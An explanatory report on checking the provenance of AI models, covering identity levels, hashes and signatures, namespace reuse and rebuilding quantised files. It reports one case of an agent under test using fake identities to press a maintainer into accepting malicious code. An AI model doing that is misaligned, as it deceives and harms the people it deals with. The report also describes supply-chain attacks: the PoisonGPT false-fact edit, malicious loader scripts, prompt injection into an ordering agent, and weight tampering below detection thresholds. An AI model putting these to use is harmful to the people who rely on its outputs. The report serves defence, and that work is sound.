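# Verifying the provenance and authorisation of AI systems, from training to retirement

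## Why an AI system needs an identity that others can check

Verifying the provenance and authorisation of an AI system means checking what the system is, where it came from, who answers for it and what it may do. Often the thing to check is a model, a trained neural network that its developers store as a large file of numbers called weights. An AI system is a model together with the software, instructions and tools around it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or changing files, with little supervision. Many developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, often on Hugging Face, a public website where anyone can open an account and upload files. Most of the checking methods come from older work on software security and computer logins, and some fit AI systems better than others.

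### Impostor models

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described in *PoisonGPT* how they made an impostor of GPT-J-6B, a well-known open model from the research group EleutherAI. They changed one fact in the model with Rank-One Model Editing, which rewrites a single association in the weights and leaves the rest almost untouched. The edited model answered "Yuri Gagarin" when a user asked who first set foot on the moon, but answered questions on other subjects as before. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which is one letter short of the real one.

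The false name and the false contents call for different defences. Huynh and Hardouin considered the name a minor problem, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real account and the trick depends on a reader not noticing that the "h" is missing. The contents worried them more. They ran the original and the edited model through ToxiGen, a standard test, and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1%. They argued from this that a platform could hardly screen out such models by testing them. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen measures how a model handles toxic language and shouldn't be expected to detect a false fact about the moon. Their conclusion is probably still right, because a tester would have to guess which of a practically unlimited number of facts someone had changed.

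The stunt did little damage. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported over 40 downloads, and Huynh told the magazine he was "pretty sure" that those people knew what they were getting. The page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI, but the notice didn't say that the model was rigged. The two also had a commercial interest, since they were writing for Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to certify where models come from. Hugging Face, which disabled the page, agreed that provenance (the record of where a model came from and how it was made and changed) is important, but called the framing an advertisement.

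Later impostors were real attacks. In May 2026, a Hugging Face page called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied, nearly word for word, the description of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds personal information in text. The genuine model was at openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). The copy came with a script that installed password-stealing software, and the script's download function had a name suggesting an integrity check. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, the page reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns.

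Popularity is poor evidence of identity, and it is easy to fake in bulk. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a November 2026 campaign in which fake accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub traded about 340,000 stars, the site's mark of approval, among themselves.

*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a security specialist named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. That is a very low rate, but the five contained hidden programs or hostile instructions, which a scanner can look for. A model edited to state a false fact, as PoisonGPT was, contains neither. The count also excludes pages that Hugging Face had already taken down.

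Agents can also impersonate others. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Incident Report* that an agent under test had used fake identities to press a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

### Four questions about one order

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to reorder medicines. The hospital built the agent on a compressed copy of an open-weight model, runs it on a rented server and lets it buy from a wholesaler. This invented case is the example throughout. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users. The pharmacy is the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. The wholesaler is a relying party, which has to decide whether to trust what it receives.

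When a hospital's AI agent sends an order to a drug wholesaler, the wholesaler could ask which model produced the order, which instance (running copy) of the model sent it, who is responsible for it, and what the sender may do. These questions have separate answers. The wholesaler mostly wants to know who will pay and whether the agent may order opioids, while the hospital's safety staff want to know which model weights are on the server. Authentication means checking that a system is the one it claims to be, and authorisation concerns what it may do and on whose authority.

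Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, draw similar lines between four levels of identity.

| Level | What it picks out | Usual evidence | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, their architecture and their training history | A hash of the weights; a model card | The compressed file on the server |
| Agent | One configuration: standing instructions, persona, tools | A hash of the instructions; an agent card | The ordering rules and the link to the wholesaler |
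| Workload | One running process | A short-lived certificate for that process | The copy running this morning |
| Delegated | Authority from a person or organisation | A token that names the principal | Permission to order listed medicines up to a monthly sum |

A model card is the maker's published description of a model. It places no obligation on anyone, and it does not guarantee that the file on a given server is the model it describes.

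"Which model?" corresponds to the model level and "which instance?" to the workload level. "Who answers for it?" and "what may it do?" both concern delegated identity. Otsuka and colleagues do not count this as a full peer of the other levels, because a model, an agent or a workload can each hold delegated authority. The remaining level, the agent, is the easiest to overlook. The same weights with new instructions are for practical purposes a different system, and Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level.

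Mixing up the levels leads people to rely on the wrong check. Every copy of the weights has the same hash, so the wholesaler cannot use it to determine whose copy is calling. The wholesaler can learn that from a certificate for the running process, but the certificate may not show which weights the process loaded.

### What makes AI systems hard to identify

A border officer can compare a face with a passport because the face stays with one person, but an AI agent has no comparable feature. Anyone with access can copy its weights, the surrounding software and even its secret key, and no test can distinguish the copies. Otsuka and colleagues point out that hundreds of instances could present the same credential (the signed or secret object a system uses to prove its identity or permissions) and so pass for one participant or cast many votes in a ballot among agents.

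AI systems can be copied and people can't, but ordinary programs are just as easy to copy. AI agents differ from ordinary programs more sharply in where their instructions come from. A payroll program does what its code specifies, so an inspector can learn much about its behaviour by checking the code. An agent also takes plain-language instructions from its system prompt (standing text supplied by the deployer), from its users, and sometimes from a document it was only supposed to read. Planting commands in such a document is called prompt injection. One sentence in a supplier's catalogue might redirect the pharmacy's orders without changing any file on the server.

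A relying party can't identify a model from a single answer, because the same weights can give different answers to the same question. The software around a language model normally picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities that the model computes. Many agents also keep no memory from one task to the next, so a relying party can't verify them by asking about shared history, as a bank does with a caller.

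Otsuka and colleagues want new identity systems for agents, designed from first principles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the opposite view. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that most of the problems are old. When people share credentials, nobody can establish who did what. Developers also give agents long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who has them and don't show who is using them. Fisher and Galluzzo propose giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it, and building on existing standards.

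Current practice lends some support to NIST's view. Otsuka and colleagues themselves cite a 2026 survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, and they rate the existing standards for identifying workloads as ready for production. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from organisations not using the standards already available. But NIST has not settled the basics either. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public what information makes up an agent's identity, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to bind it to a human being. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

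The two camps are also partly addressing different problems. The project that Booth and colleagues propose covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes, for now, external agents from untrusted sources. The wholesaler is dealing with an external agent of this kind when the pharmacy's agent first calls. NIST's case looks strong where one organisation controls both ends of the exchange, but the argument for something new is more persuasive when the exchange is between organisations.

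### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short number that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Two different files could share a hash, but nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256. HiddenLayer lists two malicious files that are both named loader.py and do nearly the same thing. Their hashes, which start 6db01158 and 6d5b1b7b, distinguish them.

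A matching hash proves that two files are the same, but not who made them. An impostor can publish a doctored file along with its correct hash. A digital signature lets others check who signed a file. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key kept secret and a public key shared with everyone. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

The arithmetic works even with small numbers. Suppose the model's maker multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, publishes 33 and 3 as the public key, and keeps 7 as the private key. The hash of the model file is 4.

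- To sign, the maker raises the hash to the private power: 4⁷ = 16,384. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, and 16 is the signature.
- To check, the hospital raises the signature to the public power: 16³ = 4,096. Dividing by 33 leaves 4, which matches the hash of the file it downloaded.
- If someone has altered the file so that its hash is now 5, the check still gives 4, and the hospital rejects the file.

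Anybody can split 33 into its primes and work out the 7. Real keys of this type (RSA) use products of 600 digits or more, which no one knows how to split in a useful amount of time. Real signing also adds some formatting to the hash first.

The hospital still has to know that the public key belongs to the maker, since a key is only a number. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that ties a name to a public key. To check it, the hospital needs the issuer's public key, which may itself come with a certificate from another issuer. The chain has to end at a key that the hospital trusts without further proof, typically one that came with its operating system or browser. If that issuer is careless, or a thief gets the maker's private key, the signature checks can still pass for something the maker never signed.

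A hospital that had EleutherAI's true hash or public key would have detected PoisonGPT's altered file at once. But the publisher of that file, which used the misspelled name "EleuterAI", could have signed it with its own keys, and the signature would have been valid for that name. The check helps only someone who already knows which name to expect. It also doesn't cover other files in the same download. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes downloads that contained genuine programs with genuine OpenAI or Anthropic signatures, alongside a malicious file that the genuine program loaded when it started.

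### Where something false could get in

The pharmacy's agent offers an attacker, or a careless colleague, at least these openings, roughly in the order of its life:

1. The hospital could download the model from an impostor's page, or get good weights with a hostile script beside them.
2. Compression rewrites the numbers in the file, so the maker's hash no longer matches, and whoever did the compressing could have changed something else as well.
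3. The owner of the rented server could run a cheaper model than the agreed one, as a seller of paid model access also could.
4. Someone could edit the agent's instructions to add a supplier or lift a spending limit, or get the same result by planting text where the agent will read it.
5. Another program could present the agent's identifier to the wholesaler.
6. A pharmacist in a hurry could lend the agent her own login, with all her rights attached.
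7. A copied storefront could take the agent's orders in place of the real wholesaler.
8. The issuer that vouches for the hospital's agents could give a certificate to a stranger.
9. An insider could delete an order from the logs.
10. After the hospital replaces the agent, its old credential could go on working for whoever finds it on a discarded disk.

Closing all of these gaps would still not make the agent safe, because a verified identity does not show that a system behaves well. The genuine model may misread a stock table and order ten times the usual dose, and every signature on the order would still be valid. An agent compromised by prompt injection keeps its credentials, and Otsuka and colleagues stress that it will pass every cryptographic check. In guidance summarised by Enterprise Security Tech, government cyber agencies warn of a case similar to the pharmacy's, in which a compromised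 agent with too many permissions can approve payments and look legitimate in the audit logs. In the UK test, AISI knew which model it was running and on whose machines.

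## Signing model files and recording how they were made

A model is usually a folder of files, so a publisher who signs it has to cover more than one file. The folder contains the weights, often in several parts, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the network reads. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over the whole collection.

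### One signature for a folder of files

The format that CoSAI recommends is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation produced. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it works for models of any size and file format. The publisher does the following:

1. Compute a hash of every file. For very large files, the publisher can hash portions separately, so that several processors share the work.
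2. Write a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash in a fixed layout.
3. Sign the manifest, and save the signature in a separate file together with the certificate or public key needed to check it.
4. Optionally, enter the signature in a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but not silently changed or removed.

To verify a signed model, the downloader needs the model, the signature file and the name or key of the expected signer. The reference tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest's list. Verification fails if there is any mismatch. Hubs often offer the same weights in several file formats. Because the manifest has a separate hash for each file, a downloader can check only the files it will use.

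CoSAI wants downloaders to run this check right after the download and again just before the software loads the model into memory, since someone could alter the files on disk in between.

### Long-lived and short-lived keys

A publisher has to guard a traditional signing key for years. A thief who copies it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name until the publisher notices and gets everyone to stop trusting the key. Genuine models signed with the same key then become doubtful too.

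Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for a stored key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The developer, or the training software itself, logs in with an existing account through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this login to a new key and stays valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into Sigstore's transparency log. Years later, a downloader can still check the signature, because the log entry shows that the signer made it before the certificate expired.

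With this method there is no old key to steal, but whoever takes over the login account can sign as the publisher. The publisher can watch the log for signatures it didn't make. Sigstore's claim that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them seems too strong, because the insider's model will pass every check until somebody reads the log and acts on it.

Long-lived keys are still useful on closed networks, which a hospital may well have. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that checking a short-lived signature requires a connection to the public signing infrastructure, so isolated systems have to use keys or certificates that their operators install. OMS allows both keys and certificates.

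In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders got their code into the company's build system, and SolarWinds then signed the result itself. The attack is therefore a poor example of leaked keys letting attackers sign malicious software, which is how CoSAI cites it. Short-lived keys would have made no difference, but a trustworthy record of what went into the build might have helped.

### What else a publisher can sign

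CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Each claim is made "as attested by identity A", so a downloader has to decide first whether to trust A.

An OMS signature currently covers only integrity, though its developers plan to add provenance and model cards. Until then, a publisher who wants to document the training needs a separate provenance statement, a signed claim that identifies a file by its hash and describes how it was produced. The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of software production. Each statement has a subject (the files and their hashes) and a predicate (the claim about them). A related framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts),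 grades how rigorous a production process is. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends in-toto statements for such claims.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six things that a training record should contain. A record for the model that the hospital wants to download might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | weights-1 and weights-2, version 2.1, with their hashes |
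| Data | Names, versions and hashes of three datasets; the rules for sampling from them |
| Code | The training script, its settings and the exact revision |
| Environment | Hash of the software package used for training; versions of the main libraries |
| Training settings | Optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size; hashed random seeds |
| Hardware | Hash of the accelerator type and driver versions |
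| Run | Started 3 March, ended 9 April; checksum of the logs; hashes of the output files |
| Signer | The publisher's training account |

The hashed entries commit the publisher to a value without revealing it. If a dispute arises, the publisher can disclose the value and anyone can check whether it matches the hash.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the components of a model or AI system, such as datasets, base models and software libraries. It is most useful when a component turns out to be faulty, because a hospital with inventories for all its systems can look up which systems contain that component. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and SPDX is also an international standard. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX for a second set of claims, about how to use the model safely. They cover whether the download contains code, which file formats it uses, what malware scanners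 found and what permissions the model needs. For a pharmacy, the claim about code is probably the most urgent, because the fake Privacy Filter page did its damage through a script.

### Refusing a model with missing evidence

Records like these offer protection only if something acts on them. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that every model must pass before entering an organisation's training or production systems. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance statements, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use warnings from tools that monitor running programs, if the organisation has them. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reason.

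In their worked case, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its file format can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would allow its release, such as conversion to a safer format or proof of who signed it. The organisation may also load the model in an isolated test environment. If the model then starts unexpected programs or tries to contact outside servers, the gate blocks it.

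*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper and reports no results. It describes three planned tests:

- Tan and colleagues would recreate a known attack on PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, in which a malicious package took the place of a real one.
- They would run the gate on malicious files that other researchers had collected from Hugging Face.
- They would feed it models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a rare input sets off.

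The main score would be the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. This score can overstate the gate's protection, since a rule can fire without stopping the attack. The planned count of false alarms on harmless models may matter more in practice. Few publishers sign their models yet, so a gate that quarantines every unsigned model would give its human reviewers so many to check that they would probably start approving them without proper review.

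Tan and colleagues concede that scanning cannot reliably find subtle backdoors. For those models, the gate can only flag that the evidence is thin.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the best-known signer. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and was the first major model hub to offer this. NVIDIA's security documentation, however, describes the signing as started and complete coverage as an "eventual goal". HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS format, names Google's hub Kaggle as another adopter.

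A signature in the catalogue does not always come from the model's maker. One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature proves that NVIDIA published those files, but the downloader has to trust NVIDIA that they match what Meta released. CoSAI argues that signing completely removes the risk of a dishonest distributor altering a model, but this is true only if the original maker signed it and the downloader checks for the maker's signature.

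Checking signatures is further behind than signing model files. NVIDIA also distributes models in ready-to-run packages, which automatically compare each downloaded file with an expected checksum (a value like a hash). NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate, manual procedure. Users look up a 64-character identifier, use it to find the right version of the model, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the verification tool. The automatic comparison catches damaged downloads, but it catches tampering only if the attacker couldn't also change the list of expected checksums.

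Kliukovkin found the same gap in KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. Kubernetes operators can already refuse to start a program whose package lacks a valid signature. But the program usually fetches the model's weights from storage after passing this check, and KServe loads whatever the storage server returns. Kliukovkin concludes that enforcing signatures at this stage "remains manual". The closest existing tool, a Sigstore add-on that Red Hat also ships, checks only the programs that an operator has labelled for it.

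Kliukovkin has proposed building the signature check into the KServe component that downloads models. In strict mode, a model with no signature would not start, because otherwise an attacker who controls the storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature file. The KServe community was still reviewing the design when he published. He openly states that he has an interest in showing that the gap exists. He reviewed tools and did not survey operators, so it's hard to say how many operators check signatures by hand.

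### What hashing costs

One possible reason for not checking is that hashing a very large file takes time. Kliukovkin timed SHA-256 on dummy files the size of real models.

| File size | Download only | Hash during download | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s (+7%) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s (+53%) |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time, because the processor can hash data faster than the data arrives. Hashing afterwards added about 20 minutes for the larger file, which at 140 GB is the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Most of that was probably reading time. The test machine's disk could read roughly 130 MB a second, so just reading the file again takes about 18 minutes, and a faster disk would shorten the delay. Kliukovkin did not time the signature check, which takes the same time regardless of the model's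 size.

Hashing time matters more when an organisation checks a model every time it loads. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, argue for doing this because insiders can tamper with stored models, citing an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. They found that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, depending on the hash method. Their system hashes the model on the graphics processor (GPU), where it will run anyway. It cuts the model into blocks, hashes many blocks at once, and then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times faster than an ordinary processor. The largest gains came with less common hash methods, because modern processors have built-in instructions that speed up SHA-256. Hashing in blocks gives a different final hash from hashing the file in one go, so the signer and the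 checker have to agree on the method.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) makes a similar case for GPUs, but uses estimates rather than measurements. It estimates that verifying a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. It also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which works out at only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. Kliukovkin's measurements are a better guide, and based on them, the time hashing takes is a weak reason to skip the check at download.

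### Valid signatures on bad models

A publisher can sign a false statement. If a company claims that its model scored 95% on a test of drug interactions when it never ran the test, its signature on that claim will still be valid. The signature does make it hard for the company to deny having made the claim. CoSAI's remedy is for downloaders to stop trusting the signer once the lie is discovered. This should deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it does little to deter somebody who creates an identity for a single upload.

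An honest publisher can also sign a bad model without knowing it. CoSAI recommends signing a model both when training ends and when it is published, because an insider could alter it in between. Poisoned training data is harder to deal with. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and Gan and Ghodsi cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and change what downloaders receive. A publisher who trains on the altered data could sign a provenance statement that is true in every field and still release a compromised model.

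Signing the data would catch some of this. Sentry lets each data provider sign its contribution and checks the data on its way into training, even when a batch mixes several sources. The check would reject an image that changed after the provider signed it, but not one that was already malicious when signed. Spoczynski and Melara point out that there is still no efficient way to bind signed claims about training data to the models that others later derive from that data.

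Kliukovkin notes that a simple signature check accepts anything the right signer has ever signed. An attacker who controls the storage server could therefore serve an old version with a flaw the publisher has since fixed, or a different model from the same publisher. Kliukovkin's design has the operator specify the expected signer, model name and, where possible, version. He lists how to tell whether a version is still current as an unsolved problem.

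### Abandoned account names

Many downloaders rely on the model's name and don't check for a signature. PoisonGPT used a misspelled account name, but an attacker can sometimes get the correct one. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again. The new owner could then upload a model under the old address, and any software that fetched the model by name would get the new one.

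The risk is harder to notice when a model has changed owners than when it has been deleted, because a deleted model causes an error before an attacker replaces it. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model, the redirect stops and the same software downloads the attacker's files.

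Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their computers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them, though on Vertex AI this was a container with limited access. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

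Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and Google has since scanned for orphaned models every day and blocked their deployment. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the general risk remained. They advise developers to request a specific revision of a model by its identifier, which depends on the revision's contents, or to keep their own copy. A signature check would also reveal the change of owner, provided the software accepts only the original publisher's signature rather than any valid one.

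### The hospital checks its download

Before downloading the model, the hospital's engineer writes down the publisher's signing identity, the model's name and the version she wants, 2.1. She takes these from the publisher's own website, because an impostor could have written the hub page. She also installs the checking tool from a source she trusts and compares its hash with a known value, as NVIDIA advises, since a fake tool could approve anything.

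She downloads the model into a holding folder. The signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the right identity. She then compares the hashes, of which only the first characters appear here:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the hospital's disk |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | 9f3c41 | 9f3c41 |
| weights-2 | 07be5d | 07be5d |
| config | c21a90 | c21a90 |
| tokenizer | 58d7e2 | e4016b |
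| setup script | not listed | 3ab8f7 |

The weights are genuine, but she rejects the download. Either somebody changed the tokenizer or the file was damaged in transit. The setup script isn't in the manifest, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover it, and it could contain anything. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject models with unlisted files, and the hospital has just as much reason to do so.

A second download, from the publisher's own site, contains only the four listed files, all the hashes match, and the manifest gives the right name and version. The engineer now knows she has the files the publisher signed. If there is no provenance statement, she knows nothing about the training data, and the hospital has to decide whether it can accept that for a system that orders medicines.

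She still can't put these files on the rented server, because the pharmacy's agent runs on a compressed copy. CoSAI's rule is that whoever changes a model signs the result, so the hospital compresses the weights, signs the new files with its own key and records the hashes of the originals as inputs. Its signature shows who compressed the model, but checking whether the compressed model is still faithful to the original requires a different kind of test.

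## Checking a compressed or fine-tuned copy against its original

Compressing a model changes its hash, so the hospital can't use the publisher's signature to tell a faithful copy from a tampered one. It has to check the compression instead. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, is even harder to check.

### How quantisation works

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 3.5 GB plus some overhead and can run on much cheaper hardware. People who run models on their own machines often use GGUF, a file format from the open-source program llama.cpp.

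llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks. For each block it stores a scale and, for each weight, a small whole number. Multiplying the two gives roughly the original weight. Take a block of four weights: 0.31, −0.12, 0.08 and 0.42. With a scale of 0.1, the whole numbers are 3, −1, 1 and 4, which give back 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. A scale of 0.105 leads to the same whole numbers but a smaller total squared error, so the program would prefer it. Some publishers also supply an importance matrix (imatrix), a table of statistics from running the model on sample text. It makes the search for a scale favour the weights that matter most.

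A signature on the new file proves who compressed it, but a dishonest compressor can sign a tampered file. The compressor is usually a third party, so no signature connects the new file to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, argue that somebody has to repeat the compression and compare the hashes. This hash comparison works only if honest repeats always produce the same file.

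### What publishers disclose

To find out how often outsiders could repeat the compression, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weight file, which left 198. For each repository they picked one typical file and looked for four things:

- the original weights
- the version of the compression program
- the imatrix, if the publisher had used one
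- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the program

None of the 198 repositories disclosed all four items. For 148, the source weights and any imatrix were available, and only the record of version and environment was missing. That count is an upper bound because it treats the source as available whenever the declared base model is public, even if the compressed model is a fine-tuned version of that base. Only 111 passed when the repository itself had to contain a full-precision file. Publishers named the llama.cpp release on 19 model cards, but no card gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting used for the compression.

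The score of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure and doesn't mean that the files can't be rebuilt. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. But a checker can guess the environment and see whether the hashes match. Liu and Tsai did this for a few repositories, and their successes show that at least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt exactly this way. Nobody has measured how many of the others can be.

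### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories, which held Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. All four repositories came from one publisher, who discloses more than most. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, because the compression program writes local file paths into the metadata.

| Information used | Exact on x86 | Exact on arm64 |
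|---|---|---|
| Model card, original weights and imatrix | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same plus the recipe for each tensor | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same plus contraction switched off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

x86 processors run most servers, while Apple's recent laptops use arm64. A tensor is one of the arrays of numbers that make up a model. The cards gave only a general label such as "Q4_K_M", but the publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe for that label. Liu and Tsai could read the real recipe from the header of the published file.

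Contraction combines the multiplication and addition in a × b + c into one operation, so the processor rounds once instead of after each step. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. Rounding twice gives 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1, and rounding once gives 0.09. Such a difference can make the search choose another scale, which changes the stored numbers. By default, the x86 builds of the recent release rounded twice and the arm64 builds rounded once, so the setting mattered only on arm64.

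Two of the failures on arm64 were harmless. In each, one tensor had blocks of zeros that the two kinds of processor store as different bytes with the same value. The file that failed on both came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapted its code to the processor of the machine that built it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none reproduced the file.

Switching contraction off raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06% increase is too small to distinguish from chance. The test covered only one model, one compression type and one text collection, so the effect elsewhere is less certain. Switching contraction off still wasn't the default in llama.cpp in September 2026.

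The imatrix is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text and the same model, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but using the new imatrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to release the imatrix itself, along with a signed hash that ties it to the compressed file.

### Telling tampering from honest differences

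Even if two untampered copies differ, a checker might recognise tampering by the size of the differences. Liu and Tsai found that switching contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit model, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored integer by one shifted its weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. A checker can therefore count the weights that moved by more than, say, 0.1 standard deviations.

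This count detected tampering with as little as 0.02% of the weights when the checker knew which two environments it was comparing. When the checker had to allow for five pairs of environments, the smallest detectable share rose to about 0.2%. An attacker could then make about two million changes to a 1.5-billion-parameter model without being detected.

Those limits are for changes scattered at random, and a careful attacker needs far fewer. Language models represent each word or part of a word by a row of numbers. Liu and Tsai made small changes to one such row, all below the threshold, and got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". This worked on two of three prompts, which shows that a statistical check can't guarantee that a file is faithful. A similar change could make an agent that orders medicines name the wrong drug.

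### Rebuilding only some of the blocks

Where exact rebuilding works, a checker could save effort by rebuilding a random sample of blocks. Suppose an attacker has altered a share p of them. One randomly chosen block is untouched with probability 1 − p. If the checker picks k blocks independently, all of them are untouched with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching the tampering is

1 − (1 − p)^k

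With p = 0.1%, a 95% chance requires 0.999^k to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the checker needs 2,995 blocks. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, so the sample is only about 0.01% of the file.

The attacker must commit to the file before the checker draws the blocks, and must not know in advance which ones will be drawn. Sparse tampering is a bigger problem. If a small fraction p of the blocks has been altered, the checker needs to rebuild about 3/p blocks for a 95% chance of detecting the change. Liu and Tsai calculate that if 100 of 27 million blocks were altered, the checker would need to rebuild about 810,000. If only one block were altered, the checker would have to rebuild 95% of the file. The change to one word's row touched very few blocks, so sampling would probably miss it. Liu and Tsai recommend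 rebuilding the whole file wherever possible.

### Recording a copy's parent

The hospital compressed its model itself, so it can write down everything a later checker will need. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever transforms a model should sign a record of all the inputs. For the pharmacy's model the record could look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent | The publisher's version 2.1, with the hashes of its weight files |
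| Recipe | Q4_K_M, with the storage type of each tensor |
| Calibration | The imatrix and its hash |
| Environment | llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type, contraction off |
| Other parts | Hashes of the tokenizer and the template for formatting conversations |
| Child | Hash of the compressed file |
| Signer | The hospital's key |

An auditor could repeat the compression from this record and compare the result with the file on the rented server. For widely used models, Liu and Tsai suggest that independent rebuilders publish signed results in a transparency log, so that ordinary users don't have to repeat the compression themselves.

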